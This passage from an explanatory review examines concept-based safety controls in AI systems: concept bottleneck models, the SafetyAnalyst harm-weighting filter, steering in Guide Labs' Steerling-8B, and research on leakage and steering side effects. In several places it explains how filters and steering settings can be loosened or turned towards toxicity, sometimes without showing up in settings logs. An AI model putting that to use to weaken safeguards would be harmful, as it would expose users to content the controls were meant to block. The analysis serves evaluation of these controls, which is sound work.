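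To train such a model, people usually have to label every example with both its concepts and the final answer. Koh and colleagues had more than 36,000 x-ray records labelled for ten concepts, and nearly 12,000 bird photographs labelled for 112 attributes such as wing colour. Their best concept models made slightly smaller errors than an ordinary model on x-rays, but on birds the best one misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary model.

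That bird model did comparatively well because the researchers trained *f* and *g* together, which lets the concept scores shift in whatever way helps the final answer. When they trained the two separately, the error rose to 24%. But training them together can make the concepts less reliable as controls, because a score that has shifted to help the answer may no longer measure quite what its label describes.

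Koh and colleagues also set out two conditions for an override to make sense. First, the model has to predict the concepts accurately, and good test results can be misleading if the test data are unrepresentative. Second, the bottleneck has to be complete, meaning that *f* receives only the concept scores. If *f* also receives the raw input, the information that the moderator removed can still reach the decision. This second condition is hard to meet in a model that writes text.

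### Concept controls in chatbots

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, first built a version that classifies text. They avoided most of the labelling work by having ChatGPT suggest concepts for each class, including 248 for positive and negative Yelp reviews. A second model then scored how closely each text matched each concept. The classifier labelled 98.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than an ordinary model.

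To clean up the concept scores, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. If ChatGPT had suggested "amazing flavours" as a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praised the food would be scored in training as having none. The scores therefore partly reflect the text's class as well as the property they are named after, which is one way leakage can arise.

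The researchers also removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier for all reviews, reasoning that people disagree about what counts as expensive. As a result, 2,726 test reviews switched from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews strongly implied overpricing, but the other 564 did not. The language model may have misjudged some of those 564, or the concept may have responded to more than price. A deployer that turned off "profanity" in a safety filter could check the newly allowed messages in the same way.

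Writing text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a set of unnamed neurons beside the named ones, and the final layer used both. As a result, a concept could still affect the output through the unnamed neurons after someone overrode its named neuron. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make its predictions useless.

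To test whether the named controls worked, they then set one concept to a high value and the rest to zero, let the model write passages without a prompt, and used another classifier to judge whether each passage matched the chosen concept.

| Type of text | Concept recognition: side route open | Concept recognition: side route closed | Steering success: side route open | Steering success: side route closed |
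|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.8% | 96.4% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.3% | 98.6% | 69% | 95% |
| News | 94.2% | 94.4% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.3% | 99.2% | 21% | 76% |

Both versions recognised concepts in existing text almost perfectly. But when the side route was open, choosing an encyclopedia topic produced text on that topic only about a fifth of the time. A deployer that checked only the accuracy of the "threat" score could easily and wrongly conclude that the control worked. To find out whether it did, the deployer would have to change the control's setting and check the output.

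The researchers also built a chatbot with four named neurons for toxicity. One activates when the user's request is benign and another when it is harmful. Turning up the third makes the chatbot's reply benign, and turning up the fourth makes it toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies followed the chosen setting about 91% of the time.

Recognising harm and responding safely are separate functions in this chatbot, so it can correctly flag a request as harmful and still answer it with instructions if someone has turned up the fourth neuron. It has only one neuron for toxic replies, which gives deployers much less choice than the category settings on a commercial filter. They couldn't use it to allow swearing while blocking advice on weapons.

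### Adding up harms and benefits

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges the user's prompt without changing the chatbot. The system assesses what might happen if an AI model gave a helpful answer, and a person can read its 28 adjustable weights.

The system first lists everyone who might be affected, then the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and then the effects of each action. It rates every effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), severity (one of four degrees) and timing (immediate or delayed). If someone asks how phishing scams work, for example, the harms include businesses losing money to fraud, and the benefits include better security training for their staff.

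The researchers had five large language models produce 18.5 million of these items for about 19,000 prompts, and used them to train two small models, one to list harms and the other to list benefits. A separate formula then adds up the effects:

*H* = Σ γ × *W*(action) × *W*(likelihood) × *W*(extent) × *W*(immediacy).

The sum covers every effect on every person or group. *W*(action) is the weight for the category of harmful action, such as self-harm or deception, and "extent" means severity. γ represents the discounts for delayed effects and for benefits. Benefits have an action weight of −1, so they reduce the total. SafetyAnalyst classifies the prompt as unsafe if *H* is above zero.

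| Weights | Number | What changing one affects |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of harmful action | 16 | Harms in that category |
| Likelihood of harm | 2 | Harms in every category |
| Severity of harm | 3 | Harms in every category |
| Likelihood and size of benefits | 5 | Benefits of every kind |
| Discounts for delay and for benefits | 2 | All delayed effects, or all benefits |

Twelve of the 28 weights are not tied to a particular harm, yet they can change the verdict on any prompt. In an example with invented numbers, the action weights are 0.8 for self-harm, 0.7 for violence and 0.6 for deception, and a medium-likelihood harm counts half as much as a high-likelihood one. Each of three prompts has a single medium-likelihood harm, all other weights on harms are 1, and the benefits are the amounts shown.

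| Prompt | Harm | Benefits | Score at first | Self-harm weight halved | Medium-likelihood weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.15, unsafe | −0.05, safe | −0.05, safe |
| Violence | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.15, unsafe | 0.15, unsafe | −0.025, safe |
| Deception | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10, unsafe | 0.10, unsafe | −0.05, safe |

Halving the self-harm weight lets one prompt through, and the settings log shows which protection changed. Halving the medium-likelihood weight lets all three through, but self-harm, violence and deception don't appear in the log. SafetyAnalyst's "medium" covers anything with a 30% to 70% chance of happening, yet the change could still sound like a sensible way to stop the filter reacting to speculative harms.

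The real system also depends heavily on likelihood. When the researchers shuffled the likelihood labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 90.9 to 82.0 on ordinary prompts from WildGuardTest, a public benchmark. Shuffling the categories of harmful action lowered the score only to 88.6, and shuffling the severity labels left it almost unchanged at 90.7.

Severity mattered so little because of how the researchers set the weights. They chose the values between 0 and 1 that best reproduced the labels on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The fitted formula gives almost no weight to minor or unlikely harms, and equal weight to the three higher degrees of severity. A serious but reversible harm therefore counts as much as a catastrophic and permanent one if everything else is the same. A deployer could change that by hand, but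 might not realise they needed to without reading the fitted values.

### How well SafetyAnalyst works

SafetyAnalyst's average F1 across public benchmarks was 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best competing safety filter, and 81.6 for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. SafetyAnalyst therefore outperformed less transparent filters while keeping its design readable.

However, that average barely measures wrongful blocks, because WildGuardTest was the only benchmark that included harmless prompts. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 100 on the others. Almost all of SafetyAnalyst's lead came from SORRY-Bench, which supplied more than half the prompts. Because every SORRY-Bench prompt was unsafe, the F1 scores can be converted into the share of harmful prompts caught, about 61% for SafetyAnalyst and 41% for WildGuard. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard did slightly better than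 SafetyAnalyst on ordinary prompts and clearly better (85.5 to 79.6) on prompts written to get past safeguards.

The weights also can't make up for a bad list of effects. SafetyAnalyst missed the danger in a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies, because it didn't list physical harm to the babies. Raising the child harm weight wouldn't fix that, since the weight would have nothing to multiply. Li and colleagues paid annotators to check the lists, and they found only 54% of the harmful effects from the two small models plausible, although they agreed more often with the likelihood and severity labels.

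SafetyAnalyst also took about six seconds per prompt to produce its lists, or three with its two models running in parallel, whereas WildGuard took 0.22 seconds to process a prompt. That delay may be acceptable for reviewing disputed decisions, but users would notice it in a live chat.

The researchers suggest that a community could label some prompts according to its own values and refit the 28 weights to match. This would be better than guessing the weights, but they leave testing it with different groups of people to future work. They did refit the weights to lists from four language models, with F1 scores between 87.7 and 91.8, but always against labels from WildJailbreak. The fitting method therefore works with different models, but it is still unclear whether it can capture different values.

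The paper also describes how a deployer might change the weights by hand. In its example, the question about phishing scored −0.05 and so only just passed as safe. A service for vulnerable people could raise the weight on deception, and the prompt would then probably be classified as unsafe. The paper suggests that businesses could raise the weight for "financial property loss", but none of the 28 weights is for that. The formula has weights for kinds of harmful action but not for kinds of effect, so a bank that cared mainly about lost money would have to adjust something broader. The paper doesn't report trying any of these changes.

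### A language model built from concepts

The AI company Guide Labs has built a general-purpose language model around concepts. It announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and released the weights, the numbers that make the model run, so that anyone could use or modify it. The company says people can suppress or amplify concepts while the model writes, without retraining it.

Just before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), Steerling-8B divides its internal state into three parts. The first combines about 33,000 named concepts, the second combines about 100,000 unnamed ones, and the third is a residual that holds whatever is left over. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, gives the score of a possible token *y* as

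ℓ(*y*) = *k* · *W*(*y*) + *u* · *W*(*y*) + ε · *W*(*y*),

where *k*, *u* and ε are the named, unnamed and residual parts, and *W*(*y*) is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Because the parts simply add up, the company can calculate exactly how much each active concept raised or lowered a token's score.

As an invented example, suppose the word "fuse" has a score of 3.5, of which 2.0 comes from a named concept for explosives, 1.2 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the residual. Removing the named concept cuts the score to 1.5. If every other candidate scores below 1.5, the model still writes "fuse". A control can therefore remove all of the named concept's contribution without removing the behaviour.

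To create the named concepts, Guide Labs built an automated system that labelled passages in over a trillion tokens of training text. Most of the labels are topics, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Topics are awkward to use as safety controls because harmful and harmless texts are often about the same topic. Suppressing explosives as a topic, for example, could plausibly weaken answers about mine clearance as well as bomb-making.

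Finding the right concept was also difficult at first. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* (2026), an outside trial of the model, found that users had to enter concepts by ID number and, as of March, had no official way to look up a number by name.

### What the unnamed concepts do

The unnamed concepts are patterns the model learned in training to capture what the named ones missed. Guide Labs interprets each one by looking at the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. If these tokens share a theme, people can give the concept a label. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one such concept for British spellings, another for words meaning "you" in six languages, and another for broken text encoding.

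People label the unnamed concepts later by interpreting them, whereas the model learned its named concepts from labelled text. On the company's own measure of coherence, unnamed concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones. But a language model rated both groups about equally clear.

A deployer can't ignore the unnamed concepts, because the final version of the model uses up to 128 of them for each prediction and only 32 named ones. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several standard tests. But the 84% includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour a person could control by name.

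The company tries to keep the groups from duplicating each other by penalising overlap during training. Overlap rose sharply late in the main training run, and an extra round of training reduced it by 19%. The penalty covers only linear overlap, which the company considers the relevant kind because the parts add up linearly in the token scores.

### Turning a concept up or down

To steer Steerling-8B, the software adds a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's internal state while the model is filling in missing tokens:

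*h* → *h* + γ*e*,

where *h* is the internal state, *e* is the direction and γ is the strength. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in SafetyAnalyst's formula.) A positive γ amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

Suppressing a concept needs a second step, which lowers the scores of tokens that the concept promotes. Subtracting the concept's contribution from every token's score also raises the scores of tokens that the concept normally lowers. When Guide Labs tried this with a concept for publishing, it boosted unrelated words such as "problem". The company fixed this by subtracting only from the scores of tokens that the concept raises.

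*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test of amplification for Guide Labs that used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Another language model scored how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the text and how good the writing was. Amplification raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

The technical report discloses more of the difficulties. When engineers tested the model after its main training run, which had not included steering, about a third of concepts never became active however strongly they steered toward them. They associate this problem with less common concepts. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt gave a better overall balance of relevance and quality than steering. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the average concept score from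 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2 and improved quality.

All of these figures are for amplification. A safety control usually has to suppress a concept, and suppression is harder to verify because the concept can be missing from one reply by chance and appear in the next.

### The test on harmful prompts

The main evidence that Steerling-8B's controls can make a model safer comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026). The company took prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the WildGuard dataset. Concept controls reduced the share that produced a harmful reply from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says that finetuning a Llama 8B base model on 10,000 corrective examples produced a smaller improvement.

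A drop of 51 percentage points without retraining is substantial, and it suggests that concept controls could be a quick way to respond to a newly discovered problem. But almost three in ten prompts still produced harmful replies. Steerling-8B was also a base model, which continues text and has had no training to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Most deployers use models that have already had safety training, and the test doesn't show whether concept controls would make those models much safer. The comparison with finetuning involves two different models, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

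The result is also weaker evidence about named concepts than it first appears, because the post gives a single figure, 29%, for two methods. One method suppresses the concepts that are active in a harmful reply, and the other copies in the whole pattern of concept activity from a reply that the company wants. The example in the post, a question about making an explosive device from household materials, uses the second method. Guide Labs recorded the pattern for "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model, which then refused.

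In that example, the company overwrote the model's reply with a refusal rather than turning down a concept called "explosives". The same pattern would presumably make the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, so the deployer still has to choose a classifier and a threshold to decide which prompts get the refusal. Guide Labs reports no results for harmless prompts, so we can't compare the 51-point improvement with a rate of wrongful refusals.

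Guide Labs ran the test on its own product and called it an initial evaluation. The company says it has only begun to test how reliable the controls are, and that their effectiveness depends on the quality of the concepts.

In June the company put the controls into Clarity, an invitation-only chatbot based on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a steering button that lets users search for a concept by name, amplify or suppress it, and compare the new reply with the old one. The comparison is useful because it lets people see the effect of a change before they rely on it.

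In Plant and Guo's safety example, the chatbot was asked to describe a computer scientist and wrote about a man. When they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the new description was gender-neutral. They concluded that people could be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. But the concept's name refers to a type of word and doesn't mention gender, and one reworded description is weak evidence about how the model would rank job applicants. To find out, an employer would have to give it matching applications from men and women.

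### The same control can do the opposite

Any control that can suppress a concept can usually also amplify it. In Steerling-8B, the two directions differ in the sign of γ, and Clarity selects "amplify" by default. Sun and colleagues' chatbot has a neuron specifically for toxic replies. SafetyAnalyst's weights can make the filter stricter or looser. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people could use steerable systems to serve harmful or biased preferences.

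Amplifying a concept inside the model can add material the model wouldn't otherwise have written, whereas loosening a content filter can only let through what it would have written anyway. In Nguyen's test, the chosen concepts were almost entirely absent from the text until steering added them.

A provider could respond by letting deployers suppress concepts but not amplify them. That would prevent the most obvious misuse, but if a model has concepts for medical warnings or for refusing a request, suppressing them weakens its protection just as amplifying a harmful concept does. A safe list of permitted changes would therefore have to specify which concepts a deployer may change, in which direction, and by how much. For Steerling-8B, such a list would restrict only people who use the model through a service that enforces it, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can set γ to any value.

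## Does changing a named concept do what its name says?

A list of permitted changes protects users only if each control on it does what its name suggests. Researchers have found that controls often don't. Setting a concept to its true value can make a classifier's final decision worse, and turning one concept up or down in a model that writes text usually changes many others.

### A true correction that makes the filter wrong

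In an invented example, a news site's filter scores each post for "violence" and "insult", computes 0.8 × violence + 0.2 × insult, and blocks the post if the result is at least 0.5. Its developers trained it on the decisions of moderators, who allowed war reports and blocked posts celebrating killings. Because the filter has no concept for journalism, it learned to match those decisions by giving "violence" a lower score when the text reads like a news story.

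A reporter's post describing a shelling gets 0.3 for violence and 0 for insult. The total is 0.24, so the filter correctly lets the post through. A reviewer sees that the post describes violence and sets the violence score to 1. The total rises to 0.8, and the filter blocks a legitimate report. The reviewer used the word "violence" correctly, but the score had come to measure something closer to "violence that isn't journalism".

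This is leakage: a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't cover. It is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something the decision depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states both ideas in terms of mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* tells you about *B*. If *C* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* is the model's score for it and *Y* is the right decision, the score leaks information about the decision when

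*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*).

On the news site, the violence score predicts the moderators' decision better than the actual presence of violence does. A score can also leak information about another concept, for instance if the violence score rises whenever a post contains an insult. The list of concepts is complete if the rest of the post adds almost no information about the right decision once you know every concept's true value.

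Concept accuracy is a poor test for leakage. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a bird photograph that showed certain concepts. The scores for several of those concepts went up, and the predictions for two of the four concepts shown became wrong, yet the model still named the species correctly. They also compared three designs with nearly the same concept accuracy on bird photographs (90.6% to 91.5%). The designs scored between 0.36 and 0.62 on a measure of whether the internal features behind each concept form one coherent group, and the design with the highest concept accuracy scored lowest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking may not be stable.

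No design avoids all of these problems, either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compared ten designs on six properties, including protection against leakage and robustness to small changes in the input, and none had all six.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. People can rarely list every concept that a decision needs, so a model confined to the listed ones will often be wrong. In one test, the models had labels for only 22 of the 112 attributes in a standard set of bird photographs. A model that could use only those 22 concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% and recognised the named concepts almost as well. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in such unnamed values as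 leakage too, because it reaches the decision without passing through a named concept.

On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the model holds any information needed for the right decision that the named concepts miss. Localisation means that the information a concept contributes stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. The news site's developers could meet both conditions by adding an unnamed value that learns to recognise journalism and has a weight of −0.6, so that it counts against blocking. The "violence" score could then be accurate. If the shelling report scored 1 for violence and 0.9 on the unnamed value, its total would be 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.26, and it would pass.

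Adding unnamed values doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that some leaky models barely respond when the concept list is incomplete. The proposed remedy is to add a training term called the intervention loss, which is the model's error when every named concept has its true value. This trains the model to use corrected concepts in its decisions. With the added term, models that had ignored corrections improved as people made more of them.

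The bird model with 500 unnamed values also weighted its named concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models, and on average 4.3 of them matched. Two training runs of the strict model matched on 4.5, while a model with unnamed values but no intervention loss matched the strict model on only 2.0.

This is good evidence that a concept control can be useful despite leakage. It is weaker evidence about what the 500 unnamed values contain. In a safety filter, one of them might treat a dialect as a sign of abuse, and nobody could find that by reading the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a problem with neural networks in general. That may be right, but a deployer that chose a concept model to see the reasons for its decisions would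 still be unable to see some of them.

### How to measure the harm from a correction

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga among the co-authors, define the intervention harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

η(*S*) = *R*(*S*) − *R*(∅).

*R*(*S*) is the model's average error after someone sets the concepts in *S* to their true values, and *R*(∅) is its average error with no corrections. The other concept scores and any unnamed values stay as the model predicted them. If η is positive, the corrections raise the model's average error.

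Suppose the original news filter faces 100 violent posts, of which 80 are war reports and 20 celebrate killings. It passes all the reports but also two of the celebrations, an error rate of 0.02. If reviewers truthfully set "violence" to 1 on every post, the filter blocks all 100, including the 80 reports it should pass, so η is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. Because η is an average, even a correction with a negative η can make some correct decisions wrong.

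### What the theorem proves

Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that corrections help. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any tolerance, however small, and any amount of harm, however large, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds to within the tolerance, and a true correction does more than that amount of harm.

The proof constructs such a case, which can be illustrated with content moderation. Let a post's true severity be violence + 3 × incitement, where each is either 0 or 1. The model has a named concept only for violence, and gets it wrong in 10% of posts. It also has an unnamed value, which is 0 if incitement matches the model's own violence score and 1 if they differ. The model works out incitement by comparing this value with its violence score.

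The table follows a war report that contains violence but no incitement, and that the model has wrongly scored as non-violent.

| | Violence | Unnamed value | Inferred incitement | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | | 0 | 1 |
| Before correction | 0 | 0 (match) | 0 | 0 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 (match) | 1 | 4 |

Correcting "violence" leaves the unnamed value at "match", so the model now infers incitement that isn't there. The squared error for this post rises from 1 to 9. The same happens to every post with a wrong violence score, so the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and η is 0.8. In general, if incitement has weight *b* and the model gets violence wrong with probability *p*, then

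η = (*b*² − 1) × *p*.

Increasing *b* can make the harm arbitrarily large. This matters less for a filter that can only block or allow, because each decision is either right or wrong, so the harm can't exceed the share of posts with a wrong violence score. If the model in this example blocked posts at a severity of 2 or more, it would make no blocking errors before the corrections and would get 10% of posts wrong after them. To meet sufficiency more closely, the construction has to make posts with wrong violence scores rarer, which also reduces the harm to a block-or-allow filter.

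The theorem is compatible with most of Espinosa Zarlenga's position. *In Defense of Information Leakage* had already called benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a model to respond well to corrections, because the response also depends on how the model uses its values when it decides. The theorem disproves a stronger claim. The model in the proof also learned to decide from uncorrected scores, so the proof doesn't test whether training on corrected ones would help. But even if a provider measures the information in its concept scores and finds that both conditions hold, it can no longer promise deployers that true corrections are safe without making corrections and counting the errors.

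### Why correcting a few concepts can be worse than correcting them all

A reviewer with many posts to get through won't check 50 concepts on each one. But the intervention loss trains the model for the case where all 50 are correct, and doesn't directly limit what the model does when only some have been corrected.

Suppose another version of the news filter has a named concept for "quotation" and computes 0.8 × violence − 0.6 × quotation. For a report that quotes a militia leader, it scores violence at 0.3 and quotation at 0.1, both too low. The total is 0.18, so the report passes. If a reviewer corrects both scores to 1, the total is 0.2 and the report still passes. If the reviewer corrects only violence, the total is 0.74 and the filter blocks the report. With 50 concepts, there are more than a quadrillion combinations of corrected and uncorrected scores, and training will have covered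 almost none of them.

Verghese and colleagues propose training the model so that each further correction never increases the error. During training, the software picks a random set of concepts *S*, sets them to their true values and measures the error ℓ. It then corrects one more concept, *i*, and measures the error again. The penalty is

max(0, ℓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − ℓ(*S*)),

so it equals any increase in error and is zero if the error stays the same or falls. The researchers call this the monotonic intervention loss and add it to the usual training terms and the intervention loss. The penalty can change the unnamed values and the way the model decides, but they stop it from acting on the concept scores. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making those scores less truthful.

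They first tested the method on artificial data with five named concepts and two to 15 hidden ones. They trained 10,500 models and tried every combination of corrections in every possible order. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders were harmful, and harm was more common when the decision depended more on hidden concepts. With the intervention loss, correcting all the named concepts helped on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

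For a more realistic test, the researchers used 11,788 bird photographs. They chose 80 different sets of 50 attributes, trained three models on each set, and tried 512 random orders of correction. With ordinary training, giving the model the correct values for all 50 attributes made its species predictions slightly worse, with an average η of 0.0198. The intervention loss lowered this to −0.0019, so full correction helped a little. But 91.2% of the orders still included at least one harmful combination, and the worst combination had an average η of 0.0054. Adding the monotonic loss reduced those figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. All three kinds of model identified about 78% of birds correctly.

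The 91.2% includes any rise in error above a hundred-millionth, and the typical harm was very small. Error here is log loss, so an η of 0.0054 means that the model's probability for the correct species typically falls by about half a percent of its value. The harm could be larger in moderation, where leaving out a concept such as journalism may reverse a decision, but this experiment gives no estimate for text.

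Corrections worked better with both extra losses, but the concept scores were slightly less accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.1461, compared with 0.1410 under ordinary training. The method also trains on random corrections, while a real reviewer corrects whatever looks most wrong. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### From one post to every post

These experiments all test corrections to single cases. A standing setting also affects items the model had scored correctly, so any claim about how leakage affects such a setting is an inference from these experiments.

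The arithmetic suggests that changing a named concept's weight can badly mislead a deployer. Suppose the owner of the original news filter wants to allow more war reporting and cuts the weight on "violence" from 0.8 to 0.5. The shelling report was already passing, so the change makes no difference to it. A post that celebrates a massacre and scores 0.9 for violence has its weighted score drop from 0.72 to 0.45, and the filter lets it through. Because the leaked information was already letting journalism through, the change mainly admits the posts that the filter was meant to stop.

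A deployer could check for this with the same subtraction that defines η. It would run labelled posts through the filter at the old and new weights, then compare missed harms and wrongful blocks separately.

### What else changes when someone steers a language model

In steering experiments, researchers add a concept's direction to a language model's internal state, as in Steerling-8B. These experiments are closer to standing settings because researchers usually apply the same change to a whole set of prompts.

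Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative, and measured how steering each one affected the others in three open models. For 15 behaviours on two of the models, and 20 on the third, they had no steering direction that reliably changed the intended behaviour. For the other behaviours, steering one also shifted 22 to 33 others, depending on the model.

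Most of these shifts were modest, with a median between 0.20 and 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but the largest tenth exceeded 0.75 points on the two bigger models. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so noise alone doesn't explain the side effects. Some concepts also had more side effects than others. On the smallest model, steering "initiative" changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

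How steering one behaviour affects a second does not reliably predict how steering the second affects the first. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, between 18% and 26% had opposite effects like this.

That undermines a common safety check, which compares the directions of two concepts inside the model and assumes that dissimilar ones won't interfere. Similarity is the same whichever concept comes first, so it can't predict opposite effects. The best version of the check explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A low similarity to the direction for refusing requests also wasn't evidence that steering had left refusals intact.

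About 64% of the variation in side effects lay along a single dimension, from long, explanatory answers to terse ones. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer carries through to later layers, and how each behaviour shows up there. For the side effects it ranked largest, this method correctly predicted 68% to 78% of the time whether the behaviour would rise or fall, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. A deployer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests because up to a third of the forecasts were wrong.

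### Steering compared with a written instruction

A deployer can also change how a model writes by prompting it, which often does less damage than steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. They scored how clearly a chosen concept appeared in the text and averaged 11 kinds of side effect, including effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. Side effects generally grew as steering got stronger. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt also did more damage on average.

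One of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model, with side effects averaging 0.12 on the researchers' normalised scale. That trade-off could suit a deployer that needs a very strong effect. Steering strength can also be adjusted by degrees, whereas a prompt offers no precise way to ask for 10% more of something. But the average weights all side effects equally, and a deployer running a medical service would care far more about truthfulness than about mathematics.

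Side effects can also be worse for some users than for others. Yang and colleagues built their steering methods on English text, then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, a simple method called DiffMean raised the concept score by 0.31 points in both English and the other languages. But it lowered fluency by 0.26 points out of 2 in English and by 0.58 in the other languages. The written prompt lowered fluency by less than 0.02 points in either case. A deployer that tested DiffMean only in English would see the intended effect but miss more than half of the fluency loss in the other languages.

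### Turning a concept down

Safety controls more often need to suppress a concept. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, tried to make two small models less toxic without making them less capable. Ordinary steering pushes on every number in the model's internal state, whether or not it has anything to do with toxicity. GAPS first selects the numbers that reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. Then, as the model writes, it pushes on one of those numbers only if its current value *h* is more typical of toxic text, which means that

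*p*(*h* | toxic) / (*p*(*h* | toxic) + *p*(*h* | non-toxic)) > 0.5.

The researchers limited two side effects. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%. The average probability the model gave to the right answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, could fall by at most 3%. They then looked for the setting that suppressed most within those limits. The table compares GAPS with DSAS, the earlier method to which they added GAPS. In a separate test, they tried to suppress seven everyday concepts, such as football and babies.

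| | Toxic replies, Gemma 3 (4B) | Toxic replies, Qwen 3 (1.7B) | Everyday concepts remaining, Gemma | Everyday concepts remaining, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53% | 59% |

On Gemma, GAPS removed more than 90% of toxic replies, while DSAS removed less than half for a similar loss of ability. So much of the damage from steering may come from crude methods and be avoidable with better ones. But even with GAPS, over half of the references to everyday concepts survived, so a deployer that turned "football" down as far as the limit on lost ability allowed would still see many references to it.

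The budget also covers only general fluency and knowledge. A model could stay within it and still become worse at helping someone describe abuse they received, because such accounts contain toxic language. A deployer would have to test for that separately.

### How far the dial can safely turn

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matching stories about 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. The direction for each pair is the difference between a model's average internal state on one set of stories and on the other. The researchers define each direction by a pair because a name alone doesn't determine it. Contrasting honesty with deception may give a different direction from contrasting honesty with tact, so two products could offer "honesty" dials that do different things.

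The directions steered the models' replies, but strong settings could degrade the text. The table gives the share of replies in which more than 30% of three-word sequences were repeats, at the highest strength tested and each model's best layer.

| | Towards the named concept | Towards its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6% | 1.9% |

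The researchers had scaled the steering strength to make it roughly comparable across models, but a setting that barely affected Gemma ruined almost half of Qwen's replies when steering in one direction. A provider that limits how far deployers can turn a concept would therefore need a separate limit for each model and each direction. All four steering studies used models with at most 12 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger, so the right limits for them could be quite different.

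Scherbakov and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting a concept's score, because a high score may come from a related concept that points in a similar direction.

### Do the labels drive the output?

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B so that its concept scores match labels. In a short forum post about the model's release, one reader argued that this training could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post includes no test of this claim, and the reader invites correction.

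The objection, taken literally, seems too strong for Steerling-8B, because its named concepts feed directly into the score for each word, and amplifying them changes the text.

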